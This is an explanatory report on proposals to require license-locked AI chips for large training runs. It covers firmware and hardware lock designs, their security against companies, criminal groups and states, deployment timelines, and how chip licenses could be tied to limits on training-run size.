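# Requiring lockable chips for large AI training runs

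## What the proposal is and how it came about

The proposed rule would require AI training runs above a set size to use only chips that stop working, or slow down, without a current license from a regulator. A company would need permission before starting such a run. The rule targets the few very large runs used to train the most capable AI models. Most of the hardware it would need exists only as designs.

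### The terms

An AI chip is a processor built for the arithmetic of machine learning. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, distinguishes AI chips from gaming cards by how fast they exchange data with each other. Data-center chips such as Nvidia's H100 do this fast enough for thousands of them to work on one job. A group of chips linked this way is called a cluster. A training run is a job in which the cluster processes large amounts of data for weeks or months and adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, until the model performs well.

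People usually measure a run's size in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is one step of arithmetic, such as an addition or multiplication. A compute threshold is the number of FLOP above which a rule applies. A covered run is one subject to the rule because of its size or assessed risk.

The other terms come from computer security. Firmware is the low-level software that a chip loads when it starts. The manufacturer signs it so that the chip can reject altered copies. A digital signature uses a pair of keys. Only the private key, which the signer keeps secret, can produce the signature. Anyone with the public key, which the signer publishes, can confirm who signed a message and that nobody has changed it since. In attestation, the chip uses its own private key to sign a report that proves its identity and which firmware it runs.

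### One run, from application to expiry

In this invented example, a company wants to train a model with 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP in a country whose compute threshold is 10²⁶. It has a cluster of 40,000 lockable chips, which are AI chips with a built-in mechanism (a chip lock) that stops or slows them when they hold no valid license. If each chip sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, the run will last about 145 days. The lock follows the design in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (Petrie, 2024), which a manufacturer could deliver as a firmware update.

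The company applies to the licensing authority, which decides on runs and holds the keys that sign licenses. The application states the run's size and purpose, who owns the chips and where they are. The authority approves the run and grants the company a training permit. The permit is a legal decision and has no effect on the chips by itself.

To get the chips running, the company sends the authority a list of their identity numbers and receives a small signed file, called a chip license, for each one. Petrie's example license names one chip, has a serial number and allows 10¹⁵ clock cycles, the ticks that pace a chip's work. A chip running at 1.7 billion cycles a second would use that up in just under seven days. Each chip therefore needs 22 licenses to complete the run, and the authority has to sign about 880,000 in total. Petrie expects software to handle most of this exchange.

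When a chip starts, its firmware checks that the authority signed the license, that the license is for this chip, and that the license's serial number is higher than any the chip has already used. If all three checks pass, the chip records the number, adds the license's allowance to its meter and works normally. The meter falls with every tick, and when it reaches zero the chip halts and looks for its next license.

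Before signing another batch of licenses, the authority can ask for attestation that the chips run the current firmware and have used up their earlier licenses. Otherwise the company could save licenses and use them after the authority stopped issuing new ones.

Now suppose that in week nine a test on the half-trained model finds a dangerous capability. The authority withdraws the permit and stops signing licenses. It doesn't need to enter the building or send a command, because each chip uses up its remaining allowance and then stops, within about a week if the company has no licenses in reserve. Petrie (2025) explains in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* that "off" is the default because nobody can reliably send a stop signal to a shielded chip in an unknown place with no internet connection. If the test had gone well, the chips would have finished the run in month five and then needed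 new licenses for any further work.

The permit concerns a model, but the license counts ticks on one chip, and the chip's meter runs down in the same way whether the chip is training a model, answering customers' questions or simulating the weather. Petrie chose this on purpose, since his 2024 design was meant only to switch chips on and off. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes a more ambitious scheme. It adds a guarantee processor, which is sealed in a tamper-resistant enclosure with the AI chip and checks the chip's work against agreed rules. The processor could, for instance, require a license only for computations above a compute threshold.

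### Why regulators look to chips

A government that wants to control AI development could try to control the data, the algorithms, the finished models or the computing power. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reviews the case for controlling computing power. The case rests on three properties, each of which holds only partly: outsiders can detect computing power, sellers can deny access to it, and engineers can count it.

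Large clusters are hard to hide because they need buildings and a great deal of electricity. But electricity use alone doesn't show whether a cluster is training AI or running a climate simulation, and Ansari knows of no published study that measures how often detecting clusters this way would raise a false alarm. A harder problem, according to Shavit, is that even at a known site, training a harmful model takes the same hardware as training a useful one, and at most the code and data differ. A regulator that has found a cluster therefore still needs another way to establish what its chips are doing.

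Denying access to chips is possible because they are physical objects, whereas anyone can copy data and algorithms. In practice, some chips still get through. *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), describes a smuggler who reportedly set up a shell company in Malaysia, bought 2,400 AI chips, installed them in a local data center to fool inspectors and then shipped them to China. A lock would make such chips much less valuable to steal or smuggle, because they would soon use up the computation their license allows.

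A threshold is possible only because computation can be counted. More computation has tended to produce more capable models fairly predictably, and *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) reports that the amount used in the largest runs grew more than fourfold a year over a decade. But a FLOP count measures danger only indirectly. As algorithms improve, developers need less computation to reach the same capability, so a fixed compute threshold for training becomes less effective over time. CNAS concludes that, for the same reason, export controls based on chip performance must keep widening to achieve the same result.

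The concentration of the chip industry also helps. TSMC fabricates most of the advanced chips, Nvidia designs most of them, and the Dutch company ASML supplies essential manufacturing equipment. O'Gara and colleagues estimate that high-end data-center AI chips made up less than 0.00025% of all chips produced in 2023, so a rule could cover nearly every relevant product through a handful of firms and barely affect the rest of the electronics trade. This concentration may not last. Ansari cites estimates that the hardware would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely, and judges that the industry could become less concentrated over roughly the same period. If that is right, a government that waits for clear evidence of danger before starting work on locks may no longer have the leverage to require them.

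### Stopping smuggling, reporting on training, preventing a run

The same features in a chip can serve quite different policies, and discussions of "chip security" often slide from one to another.

Anti-smuggling policy is concerned with where a chip is and who has it. Location verification helps by timing a chip's signed replies to servers at known places, which shows the farthest the chip could be from each server. The US Chip Security Act is an anti-smuggling policy. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman 2026) quotes the text that a House committee passed in March 2026, which calls for "reliable verification of whether the product has been illegally diverted". A company could fully comply with that requirement and still train a model of any size.

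Reporting rules cover models that developers have trained or are training. Executive Order 14110, which the US government issued in October 2023 and revoked in January 2025, required developers to report runs above 10²⁶ operations. The EU AI Act imposes extra duties, including risk assessment and incident reporting, on general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. Both depend on figures that developers supply, and Ansari finds that neither created an independent technical means of checking them. Chips that signed their own measurements could provide that check, but they would not stop a run.

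Prevention means that a training run cannot start or continue without approval. Shavit gives the strongest reason for intervening this early, which is that once a model exists, its weights can spread undetectably and run on consumer hardware, so a regulator who learns of a dangerous model afterwards may be unable to control it. Petrie and colleagues concede that a global regime for controlling computation would have "significant potential for abuse", and suggest requiring several major states to approve every rule. They also point out that hardware set up only to verify claims would give governments no new coercive power, so reporting and prevention differ in this respect even when the chips are identical. O'Gara and colleagues would consider licensing chips only where the level of risk warrants it or the users are untrusted.

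The aims are easily mixed up. Petrie's 2024 design has export controls in its title, but he introduces it as a way to prevent unregulated training of dangerous models. In a December 2024 paper that matched mechanisms to purposes, CNAS listed license locks mainly as a remedy for smuggled chips and violations of international agreements. To keep untrusted users from training advanced models, CNAS instead proposed a cap on how many chips can exchange data at high speed.

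### Where the idea came from

Shavit's paper of March 2023 proposed a way to check whether developers follow rules on AI training. In his scheme, the firmware occasionally saves a snapshot of the weights in a chip's memory, and the developer keeps a record of how it trained each model. Inspectors later take a sample of chips and test whether the snapshots match the records, while governments track chip sales so that nobody can build up a secret stock. The scheme has no lock, so it catches violators only after the fact. Shavit listed bans and approval requirements among the many rules that such monitoring could support, but he did not argue for any particular one.

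In October 2023, while tightening its export controls, the US Commerce Department invited proposals for hardware that would "create the ability to limit training of large dual-use AI foundation models". It suggested that chips with such hardware might be exempt from the controls. This offered exporters an incentive but imposed no duty on anyone who trained a model.

Two reports in 2024 introduced licensing. CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips*, by Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers, describes "operating licenses" that a manufacturer or regulator would renew periodically, backed by a security module on every high-performance data-center AI chip. Their plan put export control first and rules on training later. Knight (2024), in *Etching AI Controls Into Silicon Could Keep Doomsday at Bay*, explained to a general audience that a regulator could cut off training by refusing a new license. The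 other report, by Gabriel Kulp and colleagues at the research organization RAND, covered both licensing and a "fixed set", a group of chips that can exchange data quickly with one another but only slowly with anything outside the group.

The CNAS report comes closest of these early works to proposing a mandate. It recommended a White House order setting up a working group, under the US standards agency NIST, to get the mechanisms into all export-controlled data-center AI chips. That would govern what manufacturers build, but the report does not recommend going further and requiring developers to use only such chips for large training runs. Petrie describes both the CNAS and RAND reports as broad overviews of technical mechanisms.

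His own two papers are about engineering. In the 2024 paper, he estimated that a firmware lock could reach chips perhaps within a year, but with weak protection against physical attack. He remarks that regulation compelling a firmware update could help with chips already sold, but he leaves open who would decide on licenses. The 2025 design moves the lock into thousands of small circuits spread across the chip, and he says that how to decide on authorization is outside that paper's scope.

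The flexible hardware-enabled guarantees project, from which the guarantee processor comes, developed alongside this work from an idea by David "davidad" Dalrymple at ARIA, a British public research funder. The *flex HEGs memo* (2024) described chips that would enforce limits on the size of computations or compliance with a licensing scheme. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2024) then presented the mechanism as a tool for international governance in *Interim Report*. In their fuller report of April 2025, they write that once a secure design exists, governments "could mandate it for certain applications", and they sketch a later stage at which states verify that no run above some number of FLOP proceeds without international approval. They present this path as hypothetical, and their actual recommendations are for research funding, standards, and security requirements in export rules and government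 purchasing.

Proposals for international agreements include firmer limits. Ansari cites a "Global Compute Pause Button" from Ramiah and colleagues, which combines FLOP caps with chip licensing and chip registries, and Belfield's plan for domestic compute-based regulation and a treaty on secure chips. Ansari objects that this literature relies on mechanisms nobody has yet built to the necessary standard. He says on-chip metering, which any allowance depends on, still needs research and development.

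As of early December 2026, no known law in any country requires chip locks for training. The Chip Security Act had cleared its last committee hurdle for inclusion in the annual US defense bill (Eastland, *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*), but Congress had not yet passed it. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that the draft would have companies track chips through inspections, their own declarations or location signals. None of these methods limits the size of a training run.

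## How a chip lock works and how secure it is

A chip lock needs three parts, which O'Gara and colleagues take from the RAND report: the license, a meter that tracks how much work the chip has done, and a throttling action that stops or slows the chip when the license runs out. An attacker could try to forge or reuse a license, make the meter undercount, or keep the throttling action from taking effect. The published designs differ mainly in where they put these parts and how hard the parts are to reach.

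### Firmware licensing

The simplest design puts the whole lock in the chip's firmware. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, 2024) proposes a lock that uses security features many chips already have, so that manufacturers could deliver it within a year.

The first of these, Secure Boot, runs when the chip powers up, before any license is checked. It verifies that the manufacturer signed the firmware, and the chip won't start if the signature is wrong. The lock depends on this because the firmware contains both the license checks and the regulator's public key. Anyone who could load altered firmware could remove the checks or substitute their own public key.

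Old firmware is also a risk, because versions from before the lock carry the manufacturer's genuine signature and Secure Boot alone would accept them. Rollback protection prevents this by storing the lowest firmware version the chip will accept in a counter in permanent memory that can only go up. But if the manufacturer releases a flawed version, chips that stop updating at that version can run it indefinitely. Petrie therefore wants thorough testing before each release, a design review by researchers independent of the manufacturer, and rewards for reporting flaws.

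Once the firmware is running, the chip checks the license's signature, device ID and number, as in the earlier example. The signature covers the whole license, so a buyer who edits the allowance makes the signature invalid. The chip also rejects an allowance that makes no sense, such as a negative one. If any check fails, the chip sends an error message requesting another license and does no computation until it gets a valid one.

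How long a license lasts depends on the chip's clock speed, which Petrie doesn't give. At 1.7 billion cycles a second, his example license of 10¹⁵ cycles lasts 10¹⁵ ÷ (1.7 × 10⁹) ≈ 588,000 seconds, or 6.8 days. At 1.4 billion, it would last 8.3 days. He chose clock cycles because every AI chip can count them and they closely track how long the chip is in use, which makes them easy to use in regulations. A chip probably has several clocks, and the firmware could compare them. If they didn't match, someone might have tampered with the meter, and the chip could discard the rest of its allowance.

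Storing a few licenses ahead keeps the chip from halting between licenses. But switching the chip off loses whatever remains of the current license, because saving it would require memory that survives a power cut and that nobody outside the chip can write to. Chips in large clusters often fail and restart, so the company in the earlier example would need more than the calculated 22 licenses per chip.

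Memory also limits how the chip keeps its record of used licenses. Ordinary flash memory is easy to overwrite, and an attacker who could restore an earlier record could reuse a license. Petrie suggests storing the record in spare eFuses, microscopic fuses that the chip can blow but never restore. He guesses that a chip has only tens or hundreds to spare. If it had 100 and each license used one, licenses of 6.8 days would exhaust the supply in less than two years. For the chip to last five years, each license would have to run for about 18 days, so the chip could keep working for up to that long after the authority stopped signing licenses.

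The chip can avoid this problem without keeping a record. Each time it starts, it generates random data and asks the authority to sign it. An old license won't work because it was issued for an earlier request. This method requires the chip to communicate with the authority at every start.

Nvidia's product brief for the H100 lists signed firmware, rollback protection and key revocation. Petrie infers from this that the H100 has the essential features for a lock, though he doesn't know how much secure memory is free. He estimates that a proof of concept would take roughly three months of work and a sturdier version roughly six.

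### Thousands of small switches

Firmware licensing relies on a single check, and an attacker who bypasses it can use the whole chip. Petrie's 2025 design replaces that check with thousands of security blocks, small circuits placed among the chip's ordinary ones. Each block controls a simple but essential operation, such as adding numbers or sending a packet of data left or right according to its address.

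Each block has its own allowance, which starts at zero whenever the chip powers on, rises when the block accepts a license and falls by one with each operation the block lets through. At zero, the block stops working. A fault in any part of the chip spoils the whole computation, so an attacker would have to bypass the lock in most of the blocks, one by one, without damaging the circuits beside them.

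To renew its allowance, a block generates a fresh 128-bit random number, called a nonce. The chip's owner sends the nonce to the authority, which signs a license valid only for that nonce. The block then checks the signature against a public key that the factory permanently wired into the circuit. The block holds no secret, so an attacker gains nothing by scanning it. An attacker is also unlikely to see a nonce repeat, which would allow an old license to be reused. Petrie estimates the chance that a new nonce matches any of 36 trillion earlier ones at around 10⁻²⁵. That is about the number of licenses a million chips with 10,000 blocks each would use in five years at two renewals a day.

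If chips are off by default, the authority doesn't need to reach a hidden chip to stop it. But honest users' permitted chips also stop if the connection to the authority fails or somebody destroys the signing keys. To address this, Petrie proposes licenses that last for days, backup copies of the keys in several places, and emergency channels such as satellite links or couriers carrying storage devices.

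The blocks would take up little of the chip. Checking a signature needs about 9,000 logic gates, or 36,000 transistors at four per gate, and Petrie rounds the total for a block up to 40,000. Ten thousand blocks would use 400 million transistors, or 0.5% of the 80 billion in an H100. Ansari thinks 40,000 transistors per block leaves little to spare, because he expects the blocks to need extra circuits that disguise changes in power use and detect interference. Makers of payment cards, which face similar attacks, have had to add such circuits.

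Even if he is right, chip area probably won't be the main obstacle. Blocks five times as large would still take up only 2.5% of the chip, and a designer could use fewer of them. It may be harder to show that no route through the chip avoids all the blocks, and that a faulty block won't shut down a chip with a valid license. Petrie himself expects the blocks to complicate the chip's physical layout. The design does not yet have a working prototype.

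Renewal also requires sending data out of the building. Petrie estimates about 10 kilobytes per chip, but 10,000 nonces of 128 bits come to 160 kilobytes. For the 40,000 chips in the earlier example, each renewal would send out 6.4 gigabytes and bring back 400 million licenses, compared with 880,000 licenses for the entire run under the firmware design. Some data centers keep their most valuable models on machines with no outside connection, and their owners may object to the traffic. Random numbers look like encrypted data, so a guard checking what leaves the site couldn't easily tell whether someone had hidden part of a model among them.

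Petrie would mix several kinds of block on one chip, so that an attacker who broke one kind would still face the others. One variant uses no cryptography, in case someone finds a weakness in the mathematics. The factory gives the block 10,000 secret bits, and the authority keeps a copy. Each license reveals the 50 bits that the block requests, so 100 licenses over five years reveal at most half of the secret. Someone who had recorded every license would still need to guess about 25 unknown bits for the next one. Those bits have 2²⁵ (about 34 million) possible combinations, and trying them all would take about a year with a forced delay of one second per guess.

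### The guarantee processor

Neither of Petrie's locks distinguishes an AI training run from other computing, such as weather forecasting. The guarantee processor is meant to do this, so it sits between the AI chip and everything else and reads the data and instructions that go in and out. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) adds an interlock, which keeps the chip from executing any instruction that the processor hasn't marked as permitted.

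The processor could also work as a simple lock. Petrie and colleagues suggest that it block the chip unless the owner installs a firmware update at regular intervals, for example every three months. The authority could adjust the interval as circumstances changed.

The tamper-resistant enclosure is meant to keep the owner from cutting the processor out. One way to build it is to embed a fine mesh of conductors in the walls and measure its electrical resistance, which changes if anything breaks through. A battery keeps the sensors running when the power is off. If they detect a breach, the enclosure erases the secret keys and, in the stricter version, blows fuses throughout the AI chip, permanently disabling it. The designers keep this response separate from the guarantee processor and give it no outside connection, because otherwise a hacker might destroy thousands of chips remotely.

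Some regulators could use less protective enclosures. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, distinguish enclosures that only show damage from those that respond to it. Visible damage is enough for checking claims about work the chips have already done, because inspectors will find it later. A promise about future work needs the destructive response, because otherwise the owner could open the enclosure and keep using the chips. A rule meant to stop training runs depends on promises about future work, so chips that inspectors can't reach need the stricter, more expensive enclosures that respond to damage.

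Secure enclosures have protected small cryptographic processors for more than 20 years. IBM and Private Machines sell models certified at the highest level of FIPS 140-3, the US standard for such devices. AI chips are harder to enclose because they run hot and have many more connections. Petrie and colleagues calculate that a chip giving off 700 watts through a copper wall two centimeters thick would be at 62°C if the outside of the wall were at 20°C. They think engineers can solve the heat problem but say each design needs its own calculations.

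An enclosure holding several chips would be quicker to develop, but it would make repairs harder, and an attacker who opened it would get all the chips. A project alongside the 2024 report set out to build a demonstration unit for under $5,000, most of which would pay for the AI processor. Its builders did not intend the unit to meet the full security requirements.

Proposals differ on where to put the processor. A separate chip is easier for outsiders to audit and can serve several brands of AI chip, but a thief could intercept AI chips before assembly and use them without it. Pairing the two cryptographically, so that neither works alone, would help prevent this. Building the processor into the AI chip makes it harder to remove but requires years of cooperation from the manufacturer. Petrie and Aarne favor a third location, the card that connects the AI chip to the network, partly because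 an outside company might be able to build it. Ansari points out that nobody has published figures for how much the AI chip would slow down if another processor had to handle all its traffic.

### Slowing a chip instead of stopping it

A lock can slow a chip down instead of stopping it. In the RAND scheme, as Ansari describes it, a chip whose license expires falls back to 1% of its normal performance. At that speed, the large training run in the earlier example would take about 40 years instead of 145 days. The chip could still handle small jobs, so a late renewal would presumably do less damage than if the lock stopped the chip completely.

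RAND would build on the H100's existing performance counters, which track floating-point operations, memory use and traffic between chips. Using them would avoid the need for a new meter. Ansari considers this the weakest approach against a determined opponent, because firmware can access the counters and manufacturers made them for debugging.

Milder slowdowns are also possible. Ma and Forzani (2026), in *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, designed circuits that slow a chip by degrees while it runs. They want an operator to be able to respond to an AI model that misbehaves in use with a slowdown that matches how worrying the behavior is. They tested ten possible controls on a simulated Nvidia A100, an older data-center chip, and selected four that restrict the chip's access to its own fast memory. One shrinks a shared store called the L2 cache, another delays the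 cache's replies, a third limits how often it replies, and the fourth reduces how many sections of a smaller memory the processing cores can reach at once.

How much each control slows a language model depends on whether the model is reading or writing. When it reads a prompt, it processes many words together and keeps reusing the same data, so shrinking the cache to an eighth of its size cuts the model's speed by 80%. Making the cache take eight times as long to respond cuts it by only 3%. When the model writes its answer one word at a time, the slower cache cuts speed by 80% and the smaller cache cuts it by 3%. Chips often do both jobs, so an operator would need more than one control.

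These circuits add little hardware to a chip. The largest of the four needs about 10,700 flip-flops, each of which stores one bit. After a switch, the chip settles at its new speed within 5,000 to 80,000 clock cycles, well under a thousandth of a second. Ma and Forzani also ran six programs unrelated to language models, including graphics and scientific computing. Most slowed much less than language models did, but turning off processing cores slowed nearly all of them.

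Ma and Forzani's results leave two gaps for a mandate on training. First, they simulated models in use, not in training. The controls that work on prompt reading might also work on training, since both rely on multiplying large blocks of numbers, but that needs testing. Second, an 80% cut is much less severe than a halt. It would stretch the 145-day run to about two years, which a patient developer might accept or offset by using five times as many chips. Ma and Forzani also assume that nobody can alter the chip and that a trusted party sends a signed instruction to slow it down. Their circuits could therefore do the throttling for a lock, but somebody else would have to supply the license and the protection against tampering.

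### What each design relies on

Ansari's April 2026 review grades hardware mechanisms on four levels. "Currently deployable" means working systems exist. "Near-term" mechanisms need engineering but no fundamental research. Those that "require R&D" are plausible but have no working prototype, and "speculative" ones are ideas without a clear way to build them. He doesn't grade firmware licensing separately, and he wrote before Ma and Forzani's paper, so the table uses his closest category for both.

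| Design | What the regulator must trust | What probably fails first | Ansari's grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firmware licensing | The manufacturer's signing key and every firmware version it releases | The start-up check, under physical attack, or a flaw in one signed version | Near-term if built on existing features; requires R&D to resist a state with the chips in hand |
| Security blocks | The chip's layout and the factory | A data path that no block controls, or a backdoor in the design | Requires R&D |
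| Guarantee processor | The enclosure, the processor's code and the assembly line | The enclosure, or chips that thieves divert before assembly | Requires R&D |
| Fallback to 1% | The chip's counters and the firmware that reads them | The counters | Requires R&D |
| Gradual throttling | Unaltered circuits and whoever sends the instruction | The path that carries the instruction | Requires R&D; speculative politically |

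Petrie promises a lock within a year, while Ansari says that license enforcement in hardware still requires R&D. As the first row shows, they differ because they have different attackers in mind. Petrie accepts that firmware licensing is open to physical attack but bets that such attacks are too expensive or unreliable to repeat on thousands of chips. There is no such disagreement about the other designs, and even their supporters expect early weaknesses. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version of the guarantee processor is feasible but concede that the first versions "may need to compromise on security".

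### Companies, criminal groups and states

Most chip security protects the owner from outsiders. H100 features such as signed firmware grew out of cloud computing, where customers share machines and want their data kept from one another. A lock that enforces a license must instead withstand the owner, who has the most reason to break it and can work on the chip in a laboratory for months. Ansari quotes RAND's warning that the existing features "do not protect the operation of the GPU itself from physical attack".

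How much this matters depends on the owner. Ansari divides attackers into commercial companies, well-funded groups outside government, and states. O'Gara and colleagues use the CNAS report's division, which is based on how much attackers will spend and whether they mind being caught. The two divisions don't always match, because a state that has signed an agreement may be desperate to avoid discovery, while a criminal group with a hidden cluster may not care what an inspector would find, since no inspector will visit.

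Ansari expects an ordinary company, which has customers and a license to lose, to look for weaknesses in logic, such as poorly protected firmware, errors in the code that checks licenses, or ways of disguising one job as another. Signed firmware and a correctly configured start-up check deal with much of this, and advanced chips already have both in some form. The remaining cost is mainly engineering and testing. It recurs because flaws in logic are the easiest kind to exploit. Once one person finds a flaw, others can use it on every chip that runs the same version.

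Well-funded criminal groups can attack the hardware itself. They might measure a chip's power use or radio emissions to work out a secret key, or disturb its power supply so that a check gives the wrong answer. Petrie and Aarne describe the second method as the most common physical attack on signed firmware. Chip makers can add detectors for it, though these take some chip area and design time. Ansari notes that equipment for such attacks is sold commercially.

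The defense against such groups depends on scale, because a large training run needs thousands of chips and most physical attacks must succeed on each one separately. The main opponent Petrie considers is a secret project with a budget of $1 billion that tries to unlock at least 10,000 chips. His security blocks would force it to make thousands of precise edits on every chip, with features too small for the most common editing tools. But for 10,000 chips, that budget allows $100,000 per chip. A method that cost a few thousand dollars a chip would seem too expensive to a thief, but this project could easily afford it, so making attacks expensive by ordinary standards is not enough to secure firmware licensing.

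States have laboratories that can open a chip, photograph its layers and change individual circuits. Ansari thinks even they couldn't do this to thousands of chips one at a time. He worries more about the supply chain. A government with influence over a designer, a packaging plant or a factory could slip a backdoor into every chip from a production run, so it wouldn't have to alter them individually. Petrie proposes auditing the final design, then taking apart a random sample of finished chips and comparing them with it. The sample has to be large enough to catch a change made to only some of the chips, and examining a chip destroys it.

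Petrie and colleagues found that opening the best enclosures looks very difficult from the public literature, but they don't know whether states can do it or what it would cost per device. Ansari concludes that locks needn't be unbreakable, but that breaking them should cost ordinary attackers more than complying, and that a state that breaks them should leave traces. The model is the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors look for signs that a country has diverted nuclear material. This approach is reasonable for states that admit inspectors and fear the consequences. A state that had decided to abandon an agreement openly would ignore the traces, and only chips that disable themselves would hold it back.

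A false alarm could make a self-disabling chip shut down even though its owner has done nothing wrong. If one enclosure in a thousand gave a false alarm each year, a 40,000-chip cluster would lose 40 working chips annually. Tamper sensors also have to tolerate heat, vibration and repairs. Petrie and Aarne roughly estimate that developers would accept an extra cost for the guarantee processor as a whole of 1–2% in typical cases, 5% if regulations require it and 20% if leaders strongly support it. These are guesses, and nobody yet knows what a finished enclosure would cost to mass-produce.

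### Locks that companies have already sold

Chip companies have restricted their own products before. O'Gara and colleagues cite Intel On Demand, under which customers buy licenses to unlock certain functions of an Intel chip. According to Ansari, RAND likened its own license to this product. Intel On Demand shows that a manufacturer can build license checks into a commercial chip and run the system that issues the licenses. It provides little evidence that a lock would be secure enough for a mandate, because the stakes are lower. A customer who cheats gains a few extra functions and costs Intel some sales, while a developer who breaks a training lock gains the use of the entire cluster.

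The other precedent is Nvidia's 2021 limit on cryptocurrency mining, which Petrie uses to argue that licensing is feasible. He reasons that a lock that turns the whole chip on or off would probably be simpler, because it doesn't have to tell mining apart from other work as Nvidia's limit did. The comparison works for his design, but a rule that covered only large training runs would again require telling one kind of work from another. Petrie doesn't report how long the mining limit held, so his example is evidence about the engineering work but not about how well such a limit resists users who want to remove it.

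In both cases the manufacturer itself chose the restriction. A mandate would require the manufacturer to restrict its best customers on a regulator's behalf, perhaps for years, and to keep fixing the lock as people found flaws. As an incentive, Petrie suggests allowing the manufacturer to sell locked chips to buyers whom export controls would otherwise rule out.

### How long new locks would take

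A firmware lock could come first. Petrie estimates that a sturdy version would take six months to develop, which leaves another six for testing and release if manufacturers are to meet his one-year target. Petrie and Aarne add that the companies that make a chip's components must sign their own firmware, so a government would need their help to install a lock it wrote itself.

New hardware takes much longer. Petrie and Aarne estimate that adding a guarantee processor to all the leading chip designs would take one to four years, though they call this rough because Nvidia doesn't publish its design schedules. Older chips would stay useful for training the most advanced models for another 2.7 to 3.9 years, based on research by Epoch AI, which tracks trends in computing. Chips with the new processor would therefore take 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace the rest. If a manufacturer started work in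 January 2027, that point would come between autumn 2030 and the end of 2034. It would come later if growth in computing power slowed, because old chips would stay useful for longer.

Petrie and Aarne had hoped for large-scale deployment by 2027, because companies planned to build enormous data centers between 2025 and 2030 and might keep using them well after that. Every year of delay therefore adds to the stock of unlocked chips.

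In 2024, Petrie planned to use firmware as a stopgap and switch to hardware later, with the same kind of license for both so that the authority wouldn't have to change how it worked. His later design makes this difficult. A firmware license carries a number that the authority can choose in advance, so the authority can sign several months' worth of licenses at once. A security block accepts only a reply to the random number it has just produced, so the authority would have to answer each request as it arrived, for every block on every chip.

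## From locking chips to limiting training runs

A license in Petrie's firmware design limits the work of one chip, regardless of which job the work belongs to. A large training run uses thousands of chips, and Petrie and Aarne point out that each one may seem to be doing ordinary matrix multiplication. A mandate therefore needs some way to connect the work of many chips to one job.

### One run, counted in licenses

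Suppose a developer plans a run of 10²⁶ FLOP, half the size of the earlier example, on H100s that each perform the same 4 × 10¹⁴ useful FLOP per second. The run takes 2.5 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds, or about 29,000 chips for 100 days. At the same clock speed as before, the chips would use about 425,000 licenses of 10¹⁵ cycles each. Each license covers about 2.35 × 10²⁰ FLOP.

That last figure depends on how efficiently the developer uses the chips, because the clock keeps running even when a chip is doing no useful arithmetic. The best-documented large runs sustain about 40% of peak speed, according to *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification*, a design brief from Lucid Computing, which works on verifying what data centers do. The example assumes the same efficiency in 16-bit arithmetic. But Petrie and Aarne give the H100's 8-bit peak as 1.98 × 10¹⁵ operations per second. A developer who trained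 in 8-bit at 40% of that peak would get twice as many operations from each license and need only about 215,000 licenses. An authority that counts cycles can therefore only estimate FLOP, and its estimate will go out of date whenever engineers learn to use the chips more efficiently.

The chips could also use the same licenses for inference, which means running a finished model. A model that uses 400 billion parameters (its internal numbers) at a time needs about 8 × 10¹¹ FLOP to process one token, a fragment of a word. With 10²⁶ FLOP, the 29,000 chips could therefore process 125 trillion tokens of customers' text. If they worked at the same rate as in the training run, they would also use up the licenses in 100 days, and every meter would show the same total.

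### Adding up the allowances

The simplest remedy, which requires no change to the chips, is for the authority to add up the licenses it has signed for each applicant and convert the total into FLOP. If the total is below the compute threshold, the applicant's chips can't have completed a covered run by themselves.

This works well for small owners. A company with 1,000 H100s would need almost eight years to reach 10²⁶ FLOP, so the authority could license its chips without asking what they were for. A company with 100,000 H100s would reach that total in 29 days, even if it only used them to answer customers' questions. The authority could therefore learn almost nothing from the total about the companies that matter most, and would have to rely on what they said about their plans.

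Petrie and Aarne describe two ways a developer could hide the size of a training run. One is to claim that 80% of a data center is serving customers and 20% is training, when the whole site is working on a single run. The other is to present successive stages of one large run as unrelated smaller runs. A developer could also divide the work among several companies or cloud providers. Ansari cites a RAND calculation that someone could have disguised the training of BLOOM, an open language model that took 5.8 × 10²³ FLOP, as 58 separate jobs of 10²² FLOP each.

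To make such lies harder, the authority could sign the next batch of licenses only after receiving evidence of what the chips did under the last batch. Petrie and Aarne suggest this as a way to get promises about future use without new hardware. The lock then serves as the penalty, but the authority still needs another source of information about the run.

### Limiting fast connections

Training at the largest scale requires chips to exchange data constantly. In the most common arrangement, each group of chips works on different data and calculates adjustments to the model's weights, called gradients, which the groups must then average. Running a finished model, called inference, requires much less communication because one small group of chips can answer a request by itself. If chips could communicate quickly only within small groups, their owners could still run finished models but would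 struggle to train very large ones.

This is the reasoning behind RAND's Fixed Set, in which the manufacturer assembles the chips into a closed group called a pod. According to O'Gara and colleagues, the chips should test for changes, such as an extra chip on the network, and stop working if they detect any. Ansari describes a proposal to hold traffic outside the pod below 1 gigabyte per second, compared with the 900 gigabytes per second that the H100's fast links carry.

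A Fixed Set limits how many chips can work together but not how long they work, so a pod can still reach a higher total FLOP by running longer. To prevent a pod from reaching 10²⁶ FLOP within a year, the limit would have to be about 7,900 H100s at the example's rate. For Nvidia's newer GB200 processors, which Lucid Computing assumes sustain 4 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second in 8-bit arithmetic, it would be about 790. Pods would have to get smaller with every new generation of chips.

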